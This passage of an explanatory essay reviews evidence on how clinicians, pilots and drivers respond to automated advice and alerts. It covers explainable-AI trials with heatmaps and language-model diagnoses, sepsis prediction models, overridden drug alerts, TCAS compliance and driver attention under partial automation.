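The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heatmaps gave a clue to the bias by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But a heatmap leaves most of the checking to the clinician. She has to notice that the coloured area is bone, which is hard to see where ribs cross the lungs, then connect low bone density with age and realise that the program is using age in place of signs of infection. She still has to make the diagnosis herself. A sentence such as "this estimate is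 high mainly because of the patient's age" might have worked better, but the experiment didn't test one.

Heatmaps may add little even when a program is unbiased. In an experiment described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time alone, 87.7 percent with a program's prediction, and 88.5 percent with both the prediction and a heatmap. The improvement from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

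Expertise gives some protection against wrong AI advice, but not enough to rely on. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones.

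Clinicians can also err by rejecting correct advice. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians made the right diagnosis in only 62.5 percent of cases when the program suggested it, and in 40.0 percent when the program suggested a wrong one. They were more confident with the program switched on, whether or not its suggestion was correct.

### Two screens for one sepsis prediction

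A doctor using a sepsis score might do better with an explanation she can question. In *Comparing Explanatory and Exploratory Explainable User Interfaces for AI-Supported Clinical Decision-Making*, Fredriksdotter, Kuratomi Hernandez and Quintero (2026) built two screens for SepsisVision, a sepsis prediction system. The "explanatory" screen gave a fixed summary of the most important measurements, with a short clinical interpretation. The "exploratory" screen let clinicians investigate the prediction interactively in several ways.

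Six physicians, seven nurses or paramedics and four other health professionals used both screens, with three patients on each. For each screen, two of the three predictions were right, and the third was either a false alarm or a missed case of sepsis.

| | Explanatory screen | Exploratory screen |
|---|---|---|
| Usability, out of 100 | 85.9 | 71.3 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | Significantly lower | Higher |
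| Time on task | Significantly shorter | Longer |
| Correct decisions after seeing the prediction | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| Resisted the wrong prediction | 11 of 17 | 8 of 17 |
| – with intensive-care experience | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| – with less experience | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

On both screens, clinicians moved towards the prediction whether it was right or wrong. The exploratory screen gave them more ways to check the prediction. They took longer using it and felt more confident afterwards, but the share of correct decisions differed by only two percentage points, or one decision out of 51.

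Seventeen people were enough to show that one screen was easier and quicker, because each person used both screens, which reduces the influence of differences between people, and the effects were large enough to remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The sample was too small to show that the screens are equally safe, since the 95 percent interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about 16 points in favour of one screen to 18 in favour of the other.

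The finding about less experienced clinicians depends on three people. Even if all three changed in the same direction and nobody changed in the other, a result this one-sided would occur by chance a quarter of the time. Fredriksdotter and colleagues did not test this difference for significance. Confirming a drop in resistance from 65 to 47 percent would take about 120 clinicians per screen if each clinician used only one screen.

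They recommend showing a simple screen by default and the interactive features on request, which is again progressive disclosure. Their participants independently proposed the same design. It is sensible to try next, since the simple screen was easier to use and showed no sign of making decisions worse. But the interactive features may have misled the less experienced clinicians, who might also be the most inclined to open them.

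A doctor who correctly rejects a program's advice may still choose the wrong treatment when the case is complex. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), which used deliberately complex cases, physicians without advice chose the best treatment in 106 of 225 decisions (47.1 percent).

### Wrong advice from language models

Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, can generate fluent written explanations of a diagnosis. These should be easier to check than a coloured X-ray, but their fluency can also make mistakes sound convincing.

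*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

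Physicians who got error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for those who got some flawed ones. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points. Accuracy on the leading diagnosis alone was 90.5 percent and 76.1 percent, respectively. The second group also got sound advice on three vignettes, so the differences in averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. If the planted errors caused the whole 14-point loss, they lowered scores on the affected vignettes by about 28 points on average.

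Participants could choose whether to use the recommendations. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70 percent of them consulted ChatGPT. Neither training nor free choice was a sufficient safeguard, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much the training helped.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) varied the form of the explanation. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats, with its errors left in. The ranges in the table cover both correct and incorrect explanations.

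| Format | Average length | GPT-4 right | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 63 words | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, briefly justified | 209 words | 65% (first on the list) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 189 words | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate. They scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those with no AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

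Their figures support this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list of five. Where both diagnosis and explanation were wrong, radiologists followed 30.4 percent of the wrong diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6 percent with a bare diagnosis. This comparison is rough because the errors did not all occur in the same cases. The difference was clearer for right diagnoses, which radiologists accepted more often with step-by-step reasoning, as the students choosing between two vehicles did with the fuller display.

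Part of the benefit also came from GPT-4 being right more often when asked to reason step by step. The step-by-step format still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for this difference in accuracy. But Spitzer and colleagues found no significant advantage when they compared only cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong.

The radiologists may not have been judging the reasoning much. With the step-by-step format, they accepted 94.0 percent of correct diagnoses that came with a faulty explanation and 90.8 percent of those that came with a sound one. A doctor who already knows what a condition looks like can check a diagnosis directly against the scan. Reading the reasoning takes about half a minute longer per patient than reading a bare diagnosis, assuming four words a second. The extra time may be worthwhile when there is no hurry, but it does not seem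 to have made the radiologists more cautious.

A doctor who agrees with an AI's wrong diagnosis may have made the same mistake without help, so studies also need a baseline. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) included one. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, an assistant displayed possible diagnoses as they talked. In the others, it ran in the background without showing its suggestions, so the researchers could count how often doctors made the same errors on their own.

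When the assistant was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8 percent of cases if they could see its suggestion and 38.8 percent if they could not. Following the assistant therefore explains at most about 17 of the 55.8 percentage points, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Overall, the assistant raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's top three diagnoses included the right one from 62.3 to 74.6 percent, and lengthened consultations by 10.7 percent. The comparison somewhat overstates the assistant's benefit because the doctors could not look anything up. One of the researchers was affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

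Telling doctors which advice to doubt is a more promising approach. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 percent interval 1.4 to 13.9).

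The traffic light is closer to validation than to explanation because it shows a separate check of the answer, not the model's own account of it. It takes about a second to read. It has the same weakness that Knight and Leveson found in independently written programs, which tended to fail on the same inputs. Another model may easily spot errors that researchers planted, but a difficult case could mislead all the models and produce a green light for a wrong answer.

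### Asking for the doctor's judgement first

Another way to keep doctors from simply adopting the advice is to have them commit to a diagnosis before they see it. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested this with 70 American physicians and a customized version of GPT-4. The program's analysis was available from the start to 27 of the physicians, while the other 43 answered before reading it. Both groups could see a comparison of their own opinion with the program's, including criticisms of each diagnosis.

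In an earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), access to an ordinary version of GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses. In the later trial, physicians scored 75 percent with conventional resources, 85 percent when the program went first and 82 percent when they went first. The difference between the two orders was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the program's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

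Answering first took longer, at 688 seconds per case compared with 631. That difference was not significant either, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions.

These results do not show that seeing the advice first is safer. The program alone scored 87 percent, so most of what physicians could adopt from it was good, and Everett and colleagues did not report scores separately for right and wrong advice. Making people follow a program more closely helps only when the program is better than they are, and otherwise does harm. Among physicians who answered first, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the program's input. Some of those gains may have come from a second look at the case, because the 75 percent baseline was the same physicians' first answers.

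The second opinion was also less independent than intended, because physicians pasted their own answers into the program along with the case. In a sample of these cases, the program's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when it was not given them. The physician's answers sometimes influenced the program even though it was instructed to disregard them. A designer can avoid this by having the program analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer and withhold the result until the doctor has answered.

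Committing to an answer first does not stop people from changing it for the worse. The clinicians in the SepsisVision study also made an initial judgement and still moved towards wrong predictions. Letting people decide when they want help does not seem to be enough either. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, participants who were not clinicians could ask for advice on whether two photographs showed the same person. They followed advice more often when they had asked for it, whether it was right or wrong, presumably because they asked when they were unsure. Those who did not ask avoided some wrong advice but missed some right advice, and overall accuracy did not change.

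There is some evidence that making people think before they accept AI advice can help. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that requiring laypeople to decide before seeing the advice, wait for it or request it reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. People liked these designs less, and because the designs add a delay, they suit only decisions that can wait.

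### The argument for validation

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam (2021) argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that medicine should put less weight on explaining individual predictions and more on validating programs thoroughly. An explanation of a complex model is usually an approximation that a second method produces after the prediction. A doctor who sees an odd explanation can't tell whether the explanation or the prediction is wrong, and one who sees a sensible explanation may assume that the program reasoned as she would have. For example, a heatmap over the correct part of a lung shows where the program found something, but not whether the program identified it as pneumonia or scar tissue.

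Ghassemi and colleagues compared AI with drugs. Doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully knowing how it works, because there was evidence that it was safe and effective. The researchers still thought explanations were useful to developers and auditors, who can look for patterns across many cases.

Sandeep Reddy replied in the same journal in 2022 that medicine should keep pursuing explainability despite the faults of current methods, partly because clinicians need it to trust and account for what they do. The argument about trust looks weak given the experiments above, in which clinicians trusted wrong advice too readily. Accountability is a better reason, but an explanation that misrepresents how the system reached its advice would give the doctor a false justification.

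In 2019, Cynthia Rudin had also argued that explanations added afterwards are unreliable, but she concluded that high-stakes decisions should instead use models simple enough to read directly. A sepsis score that adds two points for low blood pressure and one for fever needs no separate explanation. Rudin argued that such models often match complex ones when the data consist of meaningful measurements, such as blood tests. Her argument would apply to much of the sepsis tool's work, though not to reading scans.

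Readable models can also reveal errors that ordinary validation would miss. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described models trained on hospital records that had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was true in the records because hospitals had sent those patients straight to intensive care. Testing on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed it, but using it to decide whom to send home could have killed people. The researchers could find and remove the rule because they could read it.

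The asthma case is a strong argument for explaining a model before its release, which fits Ghassemi and colleagues' exception for developers. It does not show that a doctor would catch the error during a shift. The evidence on heatmaps fits well with Ghassemi and colleagues' case against relying on explanations at the bedside. Jabbour and colleagues' biased program would have failed a test that reported accuracy separately for patients over 80, without a clinician having to interpret a picture of bones. The FDA no longer relies on the doctor's review for time-critical advice.

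As with TCAS, though, validation has to include the people who use the program, because they may make different decisions when the same predictions are displayed differently.

### Trials with real patients

Most of these experiments used vignettes, in which the doctor receives the relevant facts and finishes one case before starting the next. Everett and colleagues point out that real diagnosis includes taking the history, examining the patient and choosing tests, and that language models may have an advantage on vignettes because their training text contains many. As in the simulators, mistakes harm nobody and system errors are unusually common (half of the recommendations in some trials). Vignettes also leave out the interruptions of a ward.

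*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in live care with 2,069 patients at two Chinese medical centres. The chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist and gave the specialist a summary. Specialist consultations averaged 3.1 minutes with the chatbot and 4.4 minutes without it.

The researchers also checked whether specialists were copying the chatbot's assessments. A program trained to tell the two groups' clinical notes apart did little better than guessing, and the notes did not differ significantly in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence against automation bias, because a specialist who adopted a wrong suggestion for one patient in fifty would hardly change these results.

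The trial also supports *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), which argues that measures such as trust, reliance and accuracy on the AI's own task miss much of what makes a tool useful or useless to clinicians. The chatbot saved more than a minute per patient, but a count of accepted and rejected advice would have shown no benefit. Such counts are still needed where accepting wrong advice even once can kill.

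In Nairobi, a team from OpenAI and the clinic chain Penda Health studied a language model that checked clinicians' decisions during 39,849 visits (Korom et al., 2025). The model showed a green, yellow or red signal, and clinicians had to read its comment only when the signal was red. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the two groups. Detecting a health benefit from fewer errors may take a very large trial, because most patients in primary care recover anyway.

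The strongest evidence on outcomes comes from breast screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which enrolled more than 105,000 women, a program gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist instead of the usual two read the lower-risk images, while two still read those with the highest risk. The program also marked suspicious areas but did not explain its scores. Radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers, without a significant rise in false alarms. In follow-up results published in 2026, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screenings in the AI group, compared with 1.76 in the standard-reading group, so the lighter workload did not lead to more missed cancers.

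Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists did very badly when the suggestions they received about mammograms were wrong. This is compatible with the Swedish trial's result. The simulated system was wrong in 12 of its last 40 suggestions, a rate no hospital would accept, and the Swedish trial kept a second reader for the most suspicious images. Some radiologists in Sweden may still have made mistakes by following the program, but missed fewer cancers that way than it helped them find.

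A live trial can measure that balance, but it can't isolate how clinicians respond to wrong advice as a vignette study can, because no ethics committee would let researchers deliberately give clinicians dangerous recommendations for real patients.

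## What records of systems in use show about alerts and warnings

The alerts that hospitals already use are wrong often enough that researchers can study how clinicians respond to errors without planting any. Hospital computers log each alert and the response to it. Radar records how an aircraft moves after a collision-avoidance command, and cameras in cars have filmed drivers for weeks at a time.

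### Overridden drug alerts

When a doctor prescribes a drug on a computer, the software compares it with the patient's other drugs and allergies. If it finds a conflict, it shows an alert, and the doctor must either cancel the order or override the alert. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), an unreviewed preprint, covers 44 studies of alerts about potentially harmful drug combinations. Clinicians overrode 79.8 percent of these alerts on average, and between 55.4 and 95.7 percent in individual studies.

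Overriding an alert can be appropriate. Reviewers judged from 3.2 percent to over 90 percent of overrides inappropriate. An earlier review of 23 studies, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), gives the ranges by type of alert.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
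| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drugs risky for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

Reviewers within each team mostly agreed, but each team wrote its own criteria, which may explain much of the variation between studies. Only five of the 23 studies looked for harm to patients, and all five found more adverse drug effects after inappropriate overrides.

Clinicians who override an alert often say they want to check something first. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers a prompt to treat high blood pressure in people with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 times out of 1,243. In 650 of those cases, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. These are sensible reasons if the clinicians followed through, but they may have given them just to close the alert quickly.

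Clinicians may also know something the software does not take into account. Some people's genes make them slow to break down common anti-inflammatory painkillers, and *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports on 2,361 alerts about such patients. Clinicians overrode 60 percent of the alerts when the patient had taken one of these painkillers before, but 4 percent (37 of 949) when the patient had not. They probably reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug would tolerate it again.

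Overridden alerts in that study also averaged slightly more repeats than accepted ones (2.23 versus 2.01). Stronger evidence on repetition comes from a 2017 study of American primary care by Jessica Ancker and colleagues, in which clinicians' likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30 percent with each additional reminder in the same visit. Complicated patients could account for some of that fall, because they trigger more reminders and give clinicians more reasons to disagree with them.

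A high override rate is therefore poor evidence of alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, looked at 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined how to measure fatigue, which used the number of alerts. They recommend looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from a known starting level, and suggest comparing types of alert. If doctors dismiss every type equally often, they have probably stopped reading them, and the hospital should cut the number of alerts. If they mostly dismiss one important type, that alert may be badly designed, and removing others may not help.

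### Hospitals that removed alerts

In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore stopped showing alerts for intermediate-severity drug interactions but kept those for severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after. The share of medication orders that triggered an alert fell from 25.6 to 16.0 percent, and the acceptance rate rose from 5.3 to 7.4 percent. The table covers orders that triggered only one alert, for which the response is easiest to interpret.

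| Type of alert | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 398 of 19,217 (2.1%) | 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) |
| Drug allergy | 486 of 2,274 (21.4%) | 394 of 2,199 (17.9%) |
| Duplicate drug | 1,429 of 18,544 (7.7%) | 1,799 of 23,290 (7.7%) |

The acceptance rate for interaction alerts rose from 2.1 to 3.9 percent, but this doesn't show that clinicians paid more attention, because removing the intermediate alerts could account for the whole rise. Suppose that about 4,461 of the earlier alerts were severe and that clinicians accepted 175 of them, as they did later. They would then have accepted 223 of the 14,756 intermediate alerts, or 1.5 percent. Removing those would raise the overall acceptance rate to 3.9 percent even if clinicians behaved as before.

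After the number of alerts was reduced, acceptance of allergy alerts fell and acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts stayed the same. Acceptance of the remaining alerts should have risen if clinicians had been ignoring alerts because there were too many. The change still spared clinicians thousands of interruptions. It may also have let through about 223 orders that clinicians would otherwise have cancelled, and nobody knows how many of those cancellations would have prevented harm.

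The window's design may also explain the low acceptance. All the alerts for an order appeared together in the same font and colour. An interaction alert named only the categories of drug involved, and the doctor had to press "Details" to see the two drugs' names and the severity of the interaction. Progressive disclosure fails if it hides essential information. Two drug names take about a second to read, so including them would probably have been worth the extra reading time.

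A Japanese hospital chose which alerts to remove by asking its doctors. Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, surveyed physicians and dentists at Gunma University Hospital, a quarter of whom replied. Of those who replied, 81 percent found the alerts excessive and 55 percent sometimes dismissed them unread, but 39 percent said an alert had helped them prevent a serious error. The hospital then removed two unpopular alerts that together had interrupted prescribing about 13,000 times a month. One told the doctor that a drug was powerful. The other warned that prescribing seven or more drugs would reduce the hospital's payment.

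Takizawa and colleagues conclude that prescribing did not change significantly, but their analysis found a statistically significant rise of about half a percentage point in the share of prescriptions with seven or more drugs. The payment warning may have deterred a few such prescriptions, even though doctors disliked it. Prescribing of powerful drugs did not rise suddenly, and it gradually fell afterwards. The hospital recorded no harm to patients from the change.

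Hospitals can also grade alerts by how hard they are to ignore. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9 percent of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2 percent, and reminders stopped 1.0 percent. The grades covered different problems, so the form of the alert doesn't explain the whole difference. The mandatory figure may mostly reflect how hard the software makes it to proceed.

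The 52,146 reminders stopped 517 prescriptions, about one for every 100 reminders. If a doctor takes three seconds to dismiss a reminder, they took about 43 hours in total, or five minutes for each prescription stopped. That could be a good use of time if the prescriptions were dangerous, but these reminders mostly concerned low-risk problems. They may also lead doctors to dismiss other alerts unread.

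Some alerts need to be fixed rather than removed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that appears if a physician starts checking a new patient's home medicines before the pharmacist has finished. Rewriting the message would not help, because the alert appears at the wrong time. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, staff reported dismissing alerts that appeared as soon as they opened a patient's chart for another reason.

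The American Medical Informatics Association's *Best Practices for Reducing Unnecessary Medication Alerts* (2025) recommends limiting interaction alerts to severe risks and tracking override rates. The Bayview figures suggest that hospitals should also track how many orders clinicians change, because the acceptance rate can rise while that number falls.

### A sepsis model at different hospitals

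The Epic Sepsis Model, the best-known real sepsis tool, did much worse in its first large independent test than the hypothetical tool in the earlier example, which caught 80 percent of cases. Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Andrew Wong and colleagues published the test in 2021, using data from 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

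The model raised an alert in 6,971 of those stays, or 18 percent. It identified 843 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis, a sensitivity of 33 percent. Staff who examined each flagged patient once would have had to see eight to find one with sepsis. Finding one who would develop it in the next four hours would have taken 109 assessments. Many of the correct alerts added little, because only 183 concerned patients who had not received timely antibiotics, or about one in every 38 flagged stays.

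The model used antibiotic orders as an input, which was part of the problem. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the score could rise because of her own decision. An explanation that showed "antibiotics ordered" as a main contributor might have revealed this to a developer or a careful doctor, but it would not have identified the 1,709 missed patients.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. They measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. It was between 0.82 and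 0.92 for the new version, and between 0.65 and 0.84 for the old one on the same patients.

They then set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who developed sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold needed, out of 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
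| Median warning before they met sepsis criteria | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

These results show why each hospital has to choose its own threshold instead of copying another's. Emory's threshold of 37 would have missed many more of Michigan's cases, and Michigan's threshold of 14 would have produced many more false alerts at Emory. Even with each site using its own threshold, the model would flag about 190 of every 1,000 patients at Michigan and roughly 50 at MetroHealth.

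Testing at the site of use is therefore part of interface design. It determines when the alert appears, how often it interrupts staff, and what they can reasonably conclude from it. It should also determine what action the screen prompts. Across the four sites, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that develops in the next 12 hours, so prompting immediate treatment makes little sense. Over the whole hospital stay, between one in four and one in eight alerts is correct, which Wong and colleagues consider useful for adding a patient to a watch list.

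Local tests can also show which patients the model does not cover. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if no blood count is available. At Michigan, 30.1 percent of patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour without a blood count, so the researchers had to exclude them. A nurse needs to know that the lack of an alert for such a patient is not reassuring. A label such as "no reliable score yet" would tell her so and take almost no time to read.

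In Wong and colleagues' simulation, silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones much more accurate. They suggest that a bedside nurse, or a team in a meeting, could sort true alerts from false ones. Who gets the alert can also matter. In a randomized trial at MetroHealth, published in 2022, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues showed sepsis warnings to both doctors and pharmacists in the emergency department. Patients in the warning group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group.

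The newer results may still somewhat overstate the system's performance. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt staff to order both. They found, however, that recorded sepsis rates stayed steady after the new version arrived, which makes a large distortion less likely. They did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

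Makers of alert software also decide what to publish. Epic shared its own results for the new version, between 0.83 and 0.86 at three sites, with the researchers in a Microsoft Teams meeting, more than two years after the product became available to hospitals. The figures held up reasonably well, but nobody outside the company could have known that without testing the model. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version.

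### Collision-avoidance commands in service

Pilots get collision-avoidance commands far less often than prescribers get medication alerts. EUROCONTROL's radar study included 1,176 of these commands over about nine million flight hours (Drozdowski, 2020, *TCAS pilot compliance assessment based on radar data*). If the radar caught every command, that is one in about 7,650 hours, or roughly one every ten years for a pilot who flies 800 hours a year. At Bayview, the average prescriber got about 40 single medication alerts in five months.

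Alert fatigue is therefore an unlikely explanation for the poor compliance in that study. FlightGlobal reports that, across all types of command, only 38 percent of aircraft were complying correctly after eight seconds, nearly 24 percent did not follow the command, and 33 percent moved in the opposite direction. Lack of practice is a more plausible cause. *TCAS RA Survey* reports that, among pilots involved in events where a crew had not followed a command, about 5 percent said they had received no training on the system in the previous five years. Training covered the less common and more demanding commands, such as climbing through the other aircraft's altitude, only about 30 percent of the time.

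The radar study and override rates have a similar weakness. EUROCONTROL says it is "not well placed" to determine directly whether ignoring a command made a flight less safe. Some crews may have seen the other aircraft and judged correctly that they would miss it. Airlines could learn more from their own flight recorder data. IATA, the airlines' trade association, describes a method that uses this data to avoid radar's time delay and measure how quickly pilots respond.

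Many commands were also unnecessary. TCAS predicts an aircraft's path from its current movement and does not account for a planned level-off. If a jet is climbing quickly towards an altitude 1,000 feet below another aircraft, TCAS may therefore order an evasive manoeuvre even though nobody has made a mistake. Olszta and Olson analysed 36,689 commands around five American terminal areas to measure how often the alerting criteria conflict with normal, safe vertical separation.

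Aircraft makers can prevent some of these commands. One Airbus function makes the aircraft approach its assigned altitude more gently when traffic is nearby, which avoids triggering the alert. Another has the autopilot fly the manoeuvre, or shows the pilot how to fly it if the autopilot is off. The first removes a reason to doubt the system without adding an explanation. The second also adds no explanation, but it relies less on the pilot to correctly fly a manoeuvre they may not have flown for ten years.

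ACAS X, designed as the successor to TCAS, replaces TCAS's fixed time thresholds for issuing commands with a calculation of expected penalties. Its designers assigned a large penalty to a collision and smaller penalties to each command and each change of command. A computer then worked out in advance which action has the lowest expected penalty in each situation. An unnecessary command therefore adds to the expected penalty, much as rejecting a correct dose did in the earlier formula.

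The designers expected fewer unnecessary commands and fewer collisions. The evidence for this has come mainly from simulated encounters, which require an assumption about how pilots respond. If crews fly the new commands as poorly as the old ones, the benefit in service will be smaller than in the simulations.

### Reminders to watch the road

Drivers who supervise a self-steering car pay less attention as they get used to it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, lent people Volvos with a partial automation system called Pilot Assist and filmed them driving. After a month, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when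 driving manually.

A later Volvo study, with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab, found that drivers were distracted more than 30 percent of the time they used the system, according to CleanTechnica's *IIHS Study Highlights Risk Of Using Driver Assistance Technology* (2024). Some drivers became more distracted over the month, and others were from the beginning. A warning in the manual or training before the first drive would not by itself keep them attentive.

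The same institutions tested reminders with 14 people who had never used partial automation and who drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* explains that the car detected attention only through a sensor that measured turning force on the steering wheel. If a driver did not respond to a reminder, the warnings escalated, and the car eventually slowed and locked the driver out of the system.

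GM Authority's *Motorists Multitasking While Using Partial AV Systems, IIHS Study Shows* (2024) reports that the drivers triggered 3,858 attention warnings over about 12,000 miles, or about one every three miles. Some drivers soon learned the interval between reminders and nudged the wheel just in time to keep the warnings from escalating. The car's log would show a prompt response even if the driver was reading her phone between nudges.

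Escalating reminders changed drivers' behaviour. Alexandra Mueller, who led the Tesla study, called them very effective at this, but said that better safeguards were needed to turn the change into attentive driving. The drivers learned to do whatever the sensor measured, and a camera that tracks their eyes is harder to get around, although drivers can look at the road without paying attention. In 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems. Only one earned "acceptable", the second-highest grade, and none earned the highest.

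Both month-long studies used small groups, older cars and volunteers who knew they were being filmed. Being watched probably made them behave better than usual, so the distraction figures may be too low for those cars. Results could be better or worse in newer cars with eye tracking.

The car's own steering and braking may make up for some of the driver's lost attention, so less attention does not necessarily mean more crashes. In 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, examined crash and insurance records for Nissan and BMW models. They found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond those already prevented by features such as automatic emergency braking.

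Manufacturers sometimes publish much more favourable figures, based on the miles driven per crash with the system on. These can mislead because people mostly use partial automation on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Suppose that a car crashes once every two million miles on motorways and once every 500,000 miles on other roads, whether or not the automation is on. An owner who splits her miles equally between the two crashes once every 800,000 miles on average. If she uses the automation only on motorways, she crashes once every two million miles with it on. That makes the automation look two and a half times as safe as her driving overall, even though it doesn't prevent any crashes.

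By contrast, the American regulator NHTSA has since 2021 required manufacturers to report certain crashes involving these systems, but not how far the cars drove with the systems on. Some manufacturers learn of crashes automatically from their cars, while others depend on customers to tell them, so a company with better data may appear to have more crashes. A fair comparison would need the mileage on each type of road, with the system on and off, for similar cars and drivers.

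## What accident investigations found about interfaces

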